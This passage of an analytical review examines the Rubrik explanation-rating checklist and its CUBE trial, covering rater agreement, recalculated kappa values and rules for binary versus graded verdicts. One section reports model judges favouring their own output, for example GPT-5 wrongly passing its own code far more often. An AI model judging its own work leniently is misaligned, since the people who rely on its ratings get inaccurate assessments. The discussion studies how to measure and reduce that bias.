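| Fluency | Overlaps with grammaticality and conciseness |
| Persuasiveness | Too vague; stance clarity takes its place |
| Truth of likelihood (whether the reader judges the facts true or likely) | Plausibility takes its place |
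| Faithfulness, factuality, correctness, completeness, usefulness, adequacy, comprehensibility, comprehensiveness, organisation, readability, reasonableness | No separate reason, only the general one that they dropped qualities that were too task-specific or too vague |

Some of these decisions are easy to defend. If fluency and grammaticality were both on the list, a single grammatical mistake could count twice. Fidelity, at least in the sense of matching an AI model's internal workings, makes little sense for a rubric that should also work on explanations written by people.

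The case for dropping faithfulness is weaker. Faithfulness is close in meaning to fidelity, so the same reason may apply, but people's explanations can be unfaithful too, like that of the student who copied a neighbour's answer. The better reason to leave it out is that a rater who sees only the text usually can't judge it.

Correctness and factuality are the most surprising omissions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues separate language from content because models sometimes write text that is good on the surface but "factually incorrect, inappropriate, or misleading". Yet none of the content questions directly covers whether the explanation is factually correct. The designers left this out deliberately, and they also kept explanations of wrong answers to study them. They give the model judge the correct answer but instruct it to ignore whether the writer's answer was right.

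Of the checklist's questions, the one about plausibility comes closest to testing truth. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues started from a definition of a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to people. They applied it only to the evidence because Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about deception. This stops a smooth style from earning a yes, but false evidence can still pass if it sounds reasonable.

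The checklist still relies partly on clarity. The designers considered defining clarity as how clearly a writer explains the position they are arguing for. That is close to the checklist's question of whether a writer's stance comes across "clearly and unambiguously". If clarity is too vague to judge, it isn't obvious why clarity of stance is easier to judge.

### How much judgement the questions need

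Each question comes with one example that deserves a yes and one that deserves a no. Most of the definitions contain words such as "appropriate" or "tailored", so raters have to learn from the examples what counts as a yes.

The example for conciseness uses a multiple-choice question about a story. In option D, a woman explains how to use a lawnmower and other tools and then cuts the grass. The explanation that passes says that D "accurately reflects the sequence of events". The one that fails repeats the content of D as the reason for choosing it. It deserves to fail, but mainly because it is circular, and an explanation can be circular at any length.

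The explanation that fails on evidence says that C is right because it is the final part of the sequence. The one that passes says that C finishes the sequence by describing the effect of bowling the ball and what happens as a result. The failing explanation is about as informative as the one that passes on conciseness, so a writer who imitates the concise one will probably produce an explanation with no evidence.

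These examples are consistent, since an explanation can be concise and still lack evidence. But they leave writers and raters little room, because an explanation has to use details from the question to support the answer without seeming to repeat them. The mozzarella explanation, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues give as a model of plausible evidence, restates a fact from the passage, and so does the guilt explanation. A sensible rater can say that the mozzarella is needed and the chopped liver isn't. That is probably right, but the rater still has to judge what the reader needs before answering yes or no.

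The examples for appropriateness are harder to learn from. Both say that B is right because the tenses are correct and the story makes sense. The failing one adds, in brackets, "within the slightly odd context", and says that the tenses are "properly accorded" instead of "properly used". A rater might conclude that asides are inappropriate, that writers shouldn't criticise the material, or that "accorded" is the wrong word. In some settings the remark would be useful, because it warns the reader that the story only makes sense if you accept a strange premise.

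For cohesion, the explanation that fails says that C is right "because" a man is on roller blades, not a skateboard, and isn't talking to anyone, "so" he can't continue speaking. The one that passes makes the same points with "further" and "therefore". Both use linking words correctly, and the cohesion question lists "because" as a good one. The difference seems to be formality. An informal explanation could therefore fail on both cohesion and coherence, because the designers hold that an explanation can't be coherent unless it is cohesive.

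In the stance example, an explanation fails because it calls a text "clearly of a low English level" and its final section "incredibly well written". That judgement is mixed, but an essay can be weak overall and end well, perhaps because the student copied the ending.

Human raters and the model judge were also given slightly different examples. In the human version, the explanation that passes on grammar contains the misspelling "socity", which shows raters that small typos are acceptable. The model's version corrects the spelling, so it includes the rule about typos but has no example of one.

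Several questions combine more than one test. The question on word choice covers whether the language suits the context and whether the sentences are well formed, and the one on conciseness covers redundancy, irrelevance and excess. If the answer to either is no, the writer can't tell from it which test the explanation failed.

Raters answering yes or no don't have to decide how many points to give, but they still have to decide how much repetition is too much for an explanation to count as concise. Two raters who would have given the guilt explanation a three and a two out of five might now give it a yes and a no, and so assign it to different types as well as reach different verdicts.

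## What did the trial on four tasks find, and did raters agree?

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tested how much raters differ in practice by having them mark the same explanations. They used CUBE, which they named after its four tasks: commonsense reasoning, usual logical fallacies, basic reading comprehension and essay scoring.

### The explanations and their raters

All four tasks use multiple-choice questions from existing datasets, each with one correct answer. In the commonsense task, the writer picks the most likely of four endings to a short description of events. In the fallacy task, the writer names the fallacy in a statement like the one about Luke and the sheep's brains. The reading task uses questions from school English exams. In the essay task, the writer grades each essay as beginner, intermediate or advanced. The essays are by learners of English who submitted them to a practice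 website.

Seven people and six language models answered questions and explained their choices. Four of the people were contractors, who worked on every task, and three were professional English examiners, who worked only on reading and essays. The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and four open models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mixtral and Command R+). Each person answered 110 questions per task and each model answered 1,000, which produced 2,420 explanations by people and 24,000 by models.

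Only 5,060 of these 26,420 explanations received ratings, although Galvan-Sosa and colleagues describe the whole dataset as "quality-annotated" in their abstract. Two human experts and GPT-4o each rated the same 920 explanations, which cover 80 questions, and GPT-4o alone rated the other 4,140. The main findings come from the 920, of which people wrote 440 and models wrote 480.

The writers' success at choosing the right answer varied a lot between tasks:

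| Task | Options | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense endings | 4 | 70% | 79% |
| Fallacies | 7 | 69% | 69% |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 81% | 87% |
| Essay grading | 3 | 55% | 48% |

Essay grading went worst because both the models and the people avoided the top grade. A third of the essays were advanced, but the models almost never chose that grade and called about 65% of the essays intermediate. The people gave about half as many advanced grades as they should have, and the professional examiners did barely better than the contractors. The researchers deliberately gave the writers no rubric for grading essays, and they suspect that the lack of a reference point for the grades frustrated one of the writers.

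### What the raters found

The paper reports that most explanations were justifications, which gave evidence as well as a reason. This finding depends heavily on who rated the explanations. The table shows how two human experts and two of the models labelled the same 920 explanations.

| Rater | None | Commentary | Justification | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 0 | 293 | 406 | 221 |
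| Second human | 5 | 264 | 229 | 422 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 107 | 685 | 114 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 20 | 894 | 2 |

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues average the labels from two humans and GPT-4o, and report that 48% of the explanations are justifications. GPT-4o gave that label to 74%. The humans' labels alone are about 35% justifications and 35% arguments, and the second human found far more arguments than justifications. They also attribute most of the "none" labels to the humans, but in the published counts GPT-4o gave fourteen and the humans gave five.

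Raters found many more arguments in essay grading than in the other tasks, and comparatively few in reading comprehension. The researchers think that subjective tasks lead writers to argue. That may be right, but the words graders normally use could also produce this pattern. Two of the paper's examples of arguments describe an essay as "somewhat coherent" or its vocabulary as "relatively simple". Those hedges count towards an argument, but graders also commonly use them to describe intermediate English.

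In every task except fallacies, commentaries tended to accompany wrong answers and justifications tended to accompany right ones. This makes sense, since someone who has understood a passage can usually point to the relevant part of it. But the raters may also have contributed to the pattern. GPT-4o had access to the correct answers, which may have influenced its ratings despite its instructions. If it rated an explanation for a wrong answer as less coherent, that explanation counted as a bad commentary, even if it contained evidence.

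Raters judged few explanations bad, and most of the bad ones were commentaries. This is partly due to the design, which applies six quality tests to commentaries and adds only one at each later stage.

Almost all of the models' bad commentaries failed on conciseness, with rates of about 97% for the open models and 99% for GPT-4o and Claude. The usual reason was repetition, even though the models had been told not to paraphrase the question. The bad commentaries rarely failed on word choice, cohesion, appropriateness or grammar. These percentages cover only the bad commentaries, so they don't show how often the models were long-winded overall.

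In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and models rated explanations of why a system had recommended something, and both tended to rate longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). Rubrik's conciseness question encourages raters to mark long explanations down, so many readers may overlook or even like the main weakness Rubrik found in the models' writing.

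The bad explanations written by people failed mostly on coherence. This pattern comes from the contractors. The professional examiners' bad explanations failed on grammar, which is surprising for people who teach and examine English. There were so few bad explanations that the difference between the two groups may come from a handful of cases.

### Newer models

The six models date from 2024 or slightly earlier, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, so it isn't known whether they also fail mainly on conciseness.

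The nearest thing to a repetition is a master's thesis, *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* (Andersson and Wang, 2026). Andersson and Wang compared 240 explanations of Python code and of software requirement classifications, written by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. In the pairs that people and a model judge assessed, no model was consistently best on every quality, and the people and the model judge did not always agree. The thesis can't settle the question about conciseness because Andersson and Wang set a target length, such as 135 to 150 words for code.

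### How far the two humans agreed

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of explanations to which two raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa, which Radmehr and colleagues used for ClickSight, corrects this share for lucky matches, which are common if there are few labels or raters use one label most of the time. If *p*ₒ is the share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by luck, given how often each rater uses each label, then

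κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The correction for chance agreement can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges, including GPT-4o, on pairs of answers in which one was objectively better. GPT-4o picked the better answer 67% of the time, but guessing would get about 50%, and its kappa was only 0.31.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues decided against kappa because Rubrik's types are nested. If one rater chooses "commentary" and another chooses "justification", they agree that the explanation has an action and a reason, but ordinary kappa treats this as complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, but they thought it also fit nested labels poorly, so they invented their own measure with partial credit. A commentary paired with a justification scores 67%, because a commentary has two of a justification's three components.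 A commentary paired with an argument scores 50%, and "none" paired with an argument scores between 0 and 25%.

On this measure, the two humans scored 0.86 for types and 0.878 for the individual criteria. For the criteria, the measure similarly gives credit for each component and dimension the raters agree on.

Partial credit is reasonable, but the measure doesn't correct for agreement by chance, so it is hard to tell whether 0.86 is good. The label counts in the table above help answer that. The calculations below are not in the paper, but readers can repeat them from those counts.

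The second human rater classified 422 explanations as arguments and the first classified 221, so they must have disagreed about at least 201. They could have agreed on at most 714 of the 920 explanations (78%), which is the sum of the smaller of their two counts for each type: 264 commentaries, 229 justifications and 221 arguments.

Luck alone would produce quite a few of those matches. The first human used "commentary" for 32% of explanations and the second for 29%, so they would both choose it about 9% of the time even if they labelled at random. The equivalent figure is 11% for justifications and 11% for arguments, giving a total of 31%. Kappa can therefore be at most

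(0.776 − 0.311) / (1 − 0.311) ≈ 0.67.

This is the maximum, which the raters would reach only if they agreed on as many explanations as their totals allowed. The real value could be much lower.

We can get closer to it by applying the same correction to the partial-credit score. The paper doesn't list the credit given when one rater chooses "justification" and the other "argument". It might be 75%, since a justification has three of an argument's four components, or 67%, the credit for the other pair of neighbouring types. Two raters who labelled at random, in the same proportions as the humans, would score about 0.75 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. With the reported score of 0.86, kappa's formula then gives a value between 0.43 and 0.48.

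This calculation keeps the partial credit that the designers wanted, but the agreement still looks much weaker than 0.86 suggests. On a common scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) uses this scale for two automatic classifiers that gave the same label in 73% of cases but had a kappa of 0.28, which is only "fair".

Kappa can also understate agreement. It can be very low when one label dominates, even if raters nearly always match, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. This would be a problem for Rubrik's question about the action, because the answer is yes for almost every explanation. It is much less of a problem for the types, because the humans used three of them often.

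The humans therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but far too little for either of them to label explanations alone. The gap over arguments suggests that the second human may have counted more expressions as qualifiers. If so, training raters with borderline examples might fix much of the disagreement.

To check this, researchers would need a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, for each question. *EduIllustrate* (2026) reports alpha by criterion for 20 experts who rated 30 illustrated explanations. The experts agreed strongly on logical coherence (at least 0.80) and weakly on diagram layout (about 0.30). Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report only averages over the criteria, which can hide such differences, and no separate figure for how often raters agreed that an explanation was good or bad.

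### A rater who always says "justification"

A useful test of any agreement measure is how well someone could score without reading the explanations. Suppose a rater labels all 920 of them "justification". Compared with the first human, this rater gets full credit for 406, two-thirds credit for 293, and either two-thirds or three-quarters credit for 221, which gives a score between 0.81 and 0.83. Compared with the second human, the score is between 0.75 and 0.78. The average is between 0.78 and 0.81, so the two experts who read everything scored only about 0.05 to 0.08 higher.

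A judge can look accurate by always choosing the most common label, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains. Here, always choosing "justification" also makes a judge look accurate, even though the second human used that label less often than either "commentary" or "argument". Justification is the middle type, so it is always close to the other rater's choice and gets most of the credit.

Command R+ came close to being this rater. It labelled 894 of the 920 explanations justifications and scored 0.831 for types. Its score for criteria, 0.866, was the highest of any model. The scores for types on each task show how little the measure penalised it:

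| Task | Between the two humans | Command R+ with the humans | GPT-4o with the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense endings | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| Fallacies | 0.910 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Essay grading | 0.887 | 0.810 | 0.846 |

On reading comprehension, a model that gave almost every explanation the same label agreed with the humans more than they agreed with each other.

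Command R+'s overall score is slightly higher than the published rule allows. Even if a justification matched against an argument earns 75% credit, the model's label counts limit its average score with the two humans to about 0.82. The researchers may have used a slightly more generous rule than they describe, so the recalculated figures are approximate. A small change in the rule would not remove the advantage of always choosing the middle type.

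### Choosing GPT-4o as the third rater

The researchers also noticed this problem. To choose a third rater, they had all six models rate the 920 explanations. "Justification" made up 72% of the models' labels, about twice the humans' rate, so the researchers designed a second measure that penalises a model for relying on one label.

The score is a weighted F1. For each type of explanation, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of explanations of that type that the model finds. Command R+ finds nearly all the justifications but almost none of the arguments, so its F1 for arguments is low. On the weighted average across types, GPT-4o came first at 0.476, just ahead of Gemma 2 at 0.464, and Command R+ came last at 0.346.

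The weights undo some of this improvement. They combine how often the humans and the models used each type, in a proportion the paper doesn't state. Justifications would have a weight of about 35% if only the humans' labels counted and 72% if only the models' did. The models' overuse of the label therefore raises its weight in the measure meant to discourage overuse.

The ranking also can't show whether GPT-4o is good enough. The paper doesn't score the two humans against each other on the second measure, so we can't compare GPT-4o's 0.476 with human agreement. The label counts show that GPT-4o chose the same type as the first human on at most 627 of the 920 explanations (68%), and the same type as the second on at most 455 (49%). GPT-4o was probably the best of the six candidates, but that is weak support for the 4,140 ratings it made alone.

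### Did GPT-4o favour its own explanations?

GPT-4o had also written some of the explanations it rated. Earlier research had found that models can often recognise their own text and tend to favour it, so Galvan-Sosa and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for yes-or-no answers to Rubrik's thirteen questions, not for a verdict of good or bad. They consider this precaution successful because GPT-4o's own explanations were classed as bad about as rarely as those of other models.

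Similar rates are weak evidence of fairness. If GPT-4o's explanations were worse than the others, a fair judge would have failed more of them. Since the answers to the questions determine the verdict, a judge who answers them leniently will also reach a lenient verdict.

Judges can be lenient in this way even when a question has an objective answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge texts against yes/no criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed a text that had failed. On tests of computer code, most judges made this mistake more often with their own work. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as that of unrelated models, although it made few mistakes overall. On simple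 writing instructions, the effect was much smaller and statistically clear for only two judges. On medical criteria, some judges were stricter with their own work than with that of others.

GPT-4o was not among the twelve models, and some of the results support Rubrik's design. Pombal and colleagues found much less favouritism with yes/no criteria than when judges chose between two texts. Favouritism was also slightly lower when the judge answered all the criteria at once, as GPT-4o did. The precaution probably helped, but we can't rely on it to remove the bias.

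Rubrik's instructions call every writer "the user", but hiding the writer's name doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own answers either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that concealing which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of this bias. The study measured the bias by comparing how a judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. CUBE would allow a similar test, because the two humans and GPT-4o all rated the same 80 explanations written by GPT-4o.

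## Should the verdict be simply good or bad?

In Rubrik, the rater answers yes or no to each question, and those answers lead to an overall verdict of good or bad. A rubric can use yes/no questions without a good/bad verdict, or the verdict without the questions. McNeill and Krajcik mark each part of a student's answer from 0 to 2, and a teacher could still set a pass mark for the total. A rater can also answer only yes/no questions and then report a score, as Lee, Kim and colleagues do in *CheckEval* (2024), where 15 yes answers out of 20 give 0.75. The evidence supports yes/no answers considerably better than it supports a verdict that depends on every one of them.

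### Yes or no on each criterion

Suppose two raters mark the guilt explanation, which repeats Luke's menu, for conciseness out of five, and one gives it a three and the other a four. They may disagree about the repetition, or they may agree about it but use the numbers differently, perhaps because one of them hardly ever gives more than a three. Nobody can tell which from the marks. If the question is yes or no, the raters have only one boundary to agree on, and a rater who answers no can point to the chopped liver as a specific reason that others can dispute.

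Even a single model judge gives inconsistent scores to the same response. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses ten times each on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. At least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common score for the response.

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for building checklists, goes further and says yes/no answers avoid the "subjectivity of scalar metrics". This overstates the benefit, because "Is it concise?" is as much a matter of opinion as "How concise is it?"

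CheckEval is an early test of how much switching to yes/no questions helps model judges. People choose the qualities that matter for a task, divide them into narrower ones and write a yes/no question for each narrower quality. GPT-4o then suggests more questions and filters out those that are redundant or irrelevant. For spelling, the original question is whether all words are spelled correctly, and an added one covers proper nouns. The score for a quality is the share of yes answers, with every question counting equally.

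Lee and colleagues gave these lists to 12 models and compared the results with those from G-Eval, in which the judge gives each quality a single mark, typically from 1 to 5. On a set of 1,600 summaries, agreement among the 12 judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the lists. The size of the gain depends on the statistic. For replies in conversations, alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.45, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, rose only from 0.34 to 0.45. Part of the gain may come from offering the judges fewer options, although Lee and colleagues report a further analysis in which this did not explain the whole gain.

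The judges' scores also moved closer to people's, but unevenly. On the summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human marks rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, already the best judge, rose from 0.52 to 0.55. On conversations, one smaller model did worse with the checklist. Having GPT-4o mark all 1,600 summaries cost only about $22.

Human agreement on the questions was lower than these results might suggest. When three people applied the relevance questions to 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53. Lee and colleagues call this high, but it is moderate on the scale used earlier for Rubrik.

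### Does a checklist improve the judge's own verdict?

A judge can also use a checklist as an aid, answering the questions and then forming an overall view. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight model judges and six ways of generating the lists. Each judge first evaluated every case ten times without a list. It then used a list only where its ten results varied by more than a set amount, on the theory that a judge who is already consistent doesn't need one.

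When judges picked the better of two responses, this selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list. Six of the eight judges did worst with no list. When judges scored a single response from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination, and no single way of generating lists was best for every judge.

The failure on direct scoring is partly a problem with the human marks. Furuhashi and colleagues compared the judges with three experts whose ratings correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so no judge could match them closely. The researchers also read 102 checklist items that had pulled the judge's marks away from the experts'. More than 85% seemed usable, and most of those resembled criteria that people had written. So either these items covered points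 of little importance, or the experts overlooked some important ones.

The study is indirect evidence about Rubrik, because the study's judges could answer every question and still give any mark they liked, whereas in Rubrik the answers determine the verdict. The study is still a reason not to assume that a list of sensible questions will always improve a judgement.

### Two labels or three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of yes/no and graded criteria. The researchers wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, such as comparing two products and recommending one. Experts and model judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured agreement with all three labels, then again after merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". They used macro F1, the unweighted average of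 the F1 scores for each label.

Agreement between models and experts was 0.53–0.57 with three labels and 0.72–0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad.

Some of this improvement comes simply from having fewer labels. A judge who labelled at random, in the same proportions as the experts, would average 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. Correcting for this as kappa does lowers the averages to about 0.46 and 0.32. Two labels still do better, but the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.14.

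Merging the labels also didn't change the ranking of the three research systems in the study. They scored 0.68, 0.66 and 0.57 with partial credit, and 0.62, 0.60 and 0.49 without it. But these are averages over about a hundred tasks, where the effects of losing detail on individual criteria tend to even out, and someone judging a single explanation has no such average.

A third label need not reduce agreement much. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, model judges agreed on 94.1% of criteria with two labels and 92.3% with three. The third label separated criteria that the response contradicted from those it simply failed to meet. Judges probably agree more readily on this label than on "partially" because a contradiction is fairly easy to recognise, while "partially" could mean a tenth of the way or nine-tenths.

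Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, combined yes/no and graded criteria in one rubric for chatbot replies. Their judge gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four graded criteria, it was exactly right 38–58% of the time but within one step 85–93% of the time. One graded criterion, naturalness, scored 0.72 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, which is higher than the 0.64 for factual accuracy on ordinary kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking types of criteria on this evidence, since accuracy and naturalness differ in much more than the number of labels.

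The wording of criteria may matter as much as the number of labels. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement by a few hundredths. When they used two labels, having a model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 0.2, roughly as much as they had gained by dropping the third label.

### When yes and no are both reasonable

When an explanation is borderline, one competent rater may find a repeated detail helpful, another may find it redundant, and a third may think either answer is fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters like the third have to choose one answer in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

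Suppose raters are asked whether an explanation is concise, and 40% accept only "yes" as an answer, 20% accept only "no" and 40% accept both. If everyone who accepts both says yes, 80% of raters will say yes. If they all say no, only 40% will. Under majority rule, the explanation passes in the first case and fails in the second, though nobody's opinion of it has changed. A group of people and a group of model judges could therefore accept the same answers in the same proportions and still appear to disagree.

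Something like this may explain a result in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Three model judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said that a piece of work failed a rubric item, but only 22–49% of the time when they said it met the item. The researchers think that the judges treated partial fulfilment more strictly. The yes/no question had left each side free to choose its own threshold, so the private scale was still there but harder to see.

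Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable. They tested the first idea by having five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model that best matched people's forced choices performed 34% worse, by their measure, than the one their method selected. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the test to 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31%.

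"Maybe" differs from "partially satisfied" because it records that the criterion doesn't settle the case, which is useful when revising the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch add "cannot assess" for work that doesn't contain enough information to judge. The designer must decide whether such an answer counts as a failure, earns partial credit or is left out of the score. If a single "no" is decisive, that decision could determine the verdict.

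### When one failure is enough

A plain verdict on the whole explanation is useful partly because people often have to make a yes/no decision anyway, such as whether to show an explanation to a user or keep it in a dataset. A score of 0.8 leaves that decision open until someone picks a cut-off, and a stated verdict lets others challenge the cut-off. If one "no" is enough to fail, a rater can stop at the first one, and a writer who wants to dispute the result has a single answer to contest. The rule also prevents good grammar from making up for absurd evidence.

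Galvan-Sosa and colleagues chose two levels partly because a graded scale would first need validating. But a two-level scale also needs validating, because someone has to show that the line between good and bad is in a sensible place.

The all-or-nothing rule, under which one failed criterion fails the whole explanation, also compounds small rating errors. An explanation needs eight yes answers to be a good commentary in Rubrik, for the action, the reason and six dimensions. Suppose an explanation deserves all eight, and a careful rater judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of eight correct answers is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the rater would wrongly fail about a third of the good explanations. With twelve criteria, the chance of judging them all correctly falls to 54%.

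| Accuracy on each criterion | Good explanations that pass with 8 criteria | With 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 80% | 17% | 7% |

To pass 95% of good explanations on eight criteria, a rater would have to be right 99.4% of the time on each.

Real raters are rarely that accurate. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against yes/no criteria. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, about what we'd expect if each were right 97% of the time. A model judge agreed with them on 87–89.5%. On chemistry exam answers, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge matched the human graders on 78% of yes/no criteria, or 81% after seeing five marked examples. Those criteria were specific to each question, and a general one such as "Is it concise?" is probably harder to judge.

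The table can overstate or understate how many good explanations the all-or-nothing rule would fail, because only a wrong "no" can fail one. In *BLUEX v2*, most of the model's errors were wrong yeses, so with such a judge the rule would fail fewer good explanations than the overall accuracy suggests. With the strict judges in the co-scientist study, it would fail nearly all good work. Even at their best rate of 49%, only about three good pieces of work in a thousand would pass eight independent criteria.

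Errors may not be independent, either. A rater who misreads an explanation may get several answers wrong at once, which fails fewer good explanations than the same number of errors spread across many. At 95% accuracy on each of eight criteria, the share of good explanations that pass could range from 60%, if no two errors fall on the same explanation, to 95%, if errors always occur together. In Rubrik's trial, raters judged few explanations bad, so they can't have wrongly failed a third of the good ones. They may have made fewer errors than in the example, or mostly erred by answering yes when the answer was no.

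The rule does keep bad work out. If an explanation has one real flaw, the rater in the example passes it only by missing the flaw and judging the other seven criteria correctly, which happens 3.5% of the time. Suppose that 80 explanations out of 100 are good and the other 20 have one flaw each. About 53 good explanations and one flawed one pass. About 46 fail, and 27 of those are good. A pass is therefore strong evidence that an explanation meets the criteria, but a fail is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The rule might be acceptable for choosing a few safe examples for a textbook, but it is unsuitable for reporting how often a model explains itself badly, because the figure would be more than twice the true one.

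### Different rules for the same answers

A more lenient rule could allow one failure. With the same rater and eight criteria, 94% of good explanations would pass. But 71% of explanations with one real flaw would pass too, and a repeated sentence would count the same as a ridiculous piece of evidence.

Three explanations of why Jack picks the cheese illustrate the problem. The first is excellent except for its last sentence: "The right answer is A because the passage mentions that Jack enjoys mozzarella in the morning, and mozzarella is a cheese. Jack likes mozzarella." Galvan-Sosa and colleagues count a sentence as redundant if it repeats something from the question or from elsewhere in the answer, so this explanation fails on conciseness. The second, the breakfast explanation by the writer who is also called Jack, fails only on plausibility. The third is just the claim that A is the most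 natural answer, with no evidence for a rater to find plausible.

The table applies four rules to ten of Rubrik's criteria, leaving out the criteria for arguments. The last rule requires the action, reason, evidence and plausibility, and scores the other six criteria as points.

| Rule | Mozzarella, with a repeated sentence | Breakfast | "Most natural answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik's own | Bad commentary | Bad justification | Good commentary |
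| All ten must be yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Share of yes answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Four compulsory, six for points | Pass, 5 out of 6 | Fail | Fail |

Rubrik, where raters stop at the first failed stage, ranks the emptiest explanation highest. Requiring all ten criteria gives the three explanations the same verdict. Adding up points improves the mozzarella explanation's result but gives the breakfast explanation the same score. Only the rule that makes some criteria compulsory ranks the three as most readers would.

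Weights can achieve something similar. If plausibility is worth five points and every other criterion is worth one, the scores become 0.93, 0.64 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors, and label the heaviest criteria mandatory. However, a response that fails a mandatory criterion only loses points. They acknowledge that a total of 60% could mean a dangerous gap or merely a lack of polish.

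*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives a score of zero to any response that fails even one core criterion. Its tasks are professional problems where a competent answer can miss the point. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company but sets a 48-hour deadline, which suggests the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. A model that values the company carefully but doesn't notice this has solved the wrong problem. The best of 16 models passed the core criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Responses that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a rule that simply added up points would have given them partial credit.

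This rule is only as good as the choice of core criteria, and here the choice favours the answer we already wanted. But it is easier to apply reliably than a rule that requires all ten criteria. A rater who judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time will get all four core criteria right for 81% of good explanations, and all ten right for 60%. This is a reason to keep the core list short and to have a second rater check any explanation that fails it.

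### Good explanations and the best ones

Any cut-off discards information. If explanations have true scores out of ten and the pass mark is six, those scoring 5.9 and 6.1 get opposite verdicts, while those scoring 6.1 and 9.8 get the same one. Two models could each have a 90% pass rate even if one's passing explanations score just above six and the other's score close to ten.

We learn less from a good-or-bad verdict as explanations improve. One bit is the information we get from a fair coin toss. If half of the explanations pass, each verdict also gives us one bit. If 95% pass, each verdict gives us about 0.29 bits on average, because we could nearly always have guessed the result.

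Adding up yes/no answers helps distinguish explanations until most of them get every point, as GPT-5's interpretations did on two of ClickSight's four criteria. A mozzarella explanation that also shows why each of the other options is wrong would score no higher on Rubrik than one that doesn't, even if a reader learned much more from it.

This problem is worse for long texts. Lee and colleagues note that a long text may be clear in its first half and confused in its second, so neither "yes" nor "no" describes it well. A rater could answer separately for each paragraph, but that would take more work. The problem is smaller for explanations of two or three sentences.

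Scores can also bunch together on a graded scale. In the study of 12 judges who rated responses repeatedly, ratings gathered near the top of both scales. A ten-point scale is of little use for finding the best explanations if most of them get an eight or a nine.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared rating scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six tests, including summaries, chatbot answers and moral choices. The average human and model ratings were closest on 0–5 and furthest apart on 0–10, though the best scale varied between tests. Judges were much less consistent across scales when rating open-ended quality than when rating tasks with clearer answers.

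This result can't settle whether fewer levels are better, though people sometimes read such results that way. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater using 0–5 could give a 3.7 and had far more than six levels available. They also didn't test a yes/no scale. Earlier studies that they cite found that people rating generated text were usually more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite when comparing models with experts. Human raters may be able to use small differences that model judges can't reproduce, or the findings may differ because the tasks did. Nobody has run the comparison on explanations.

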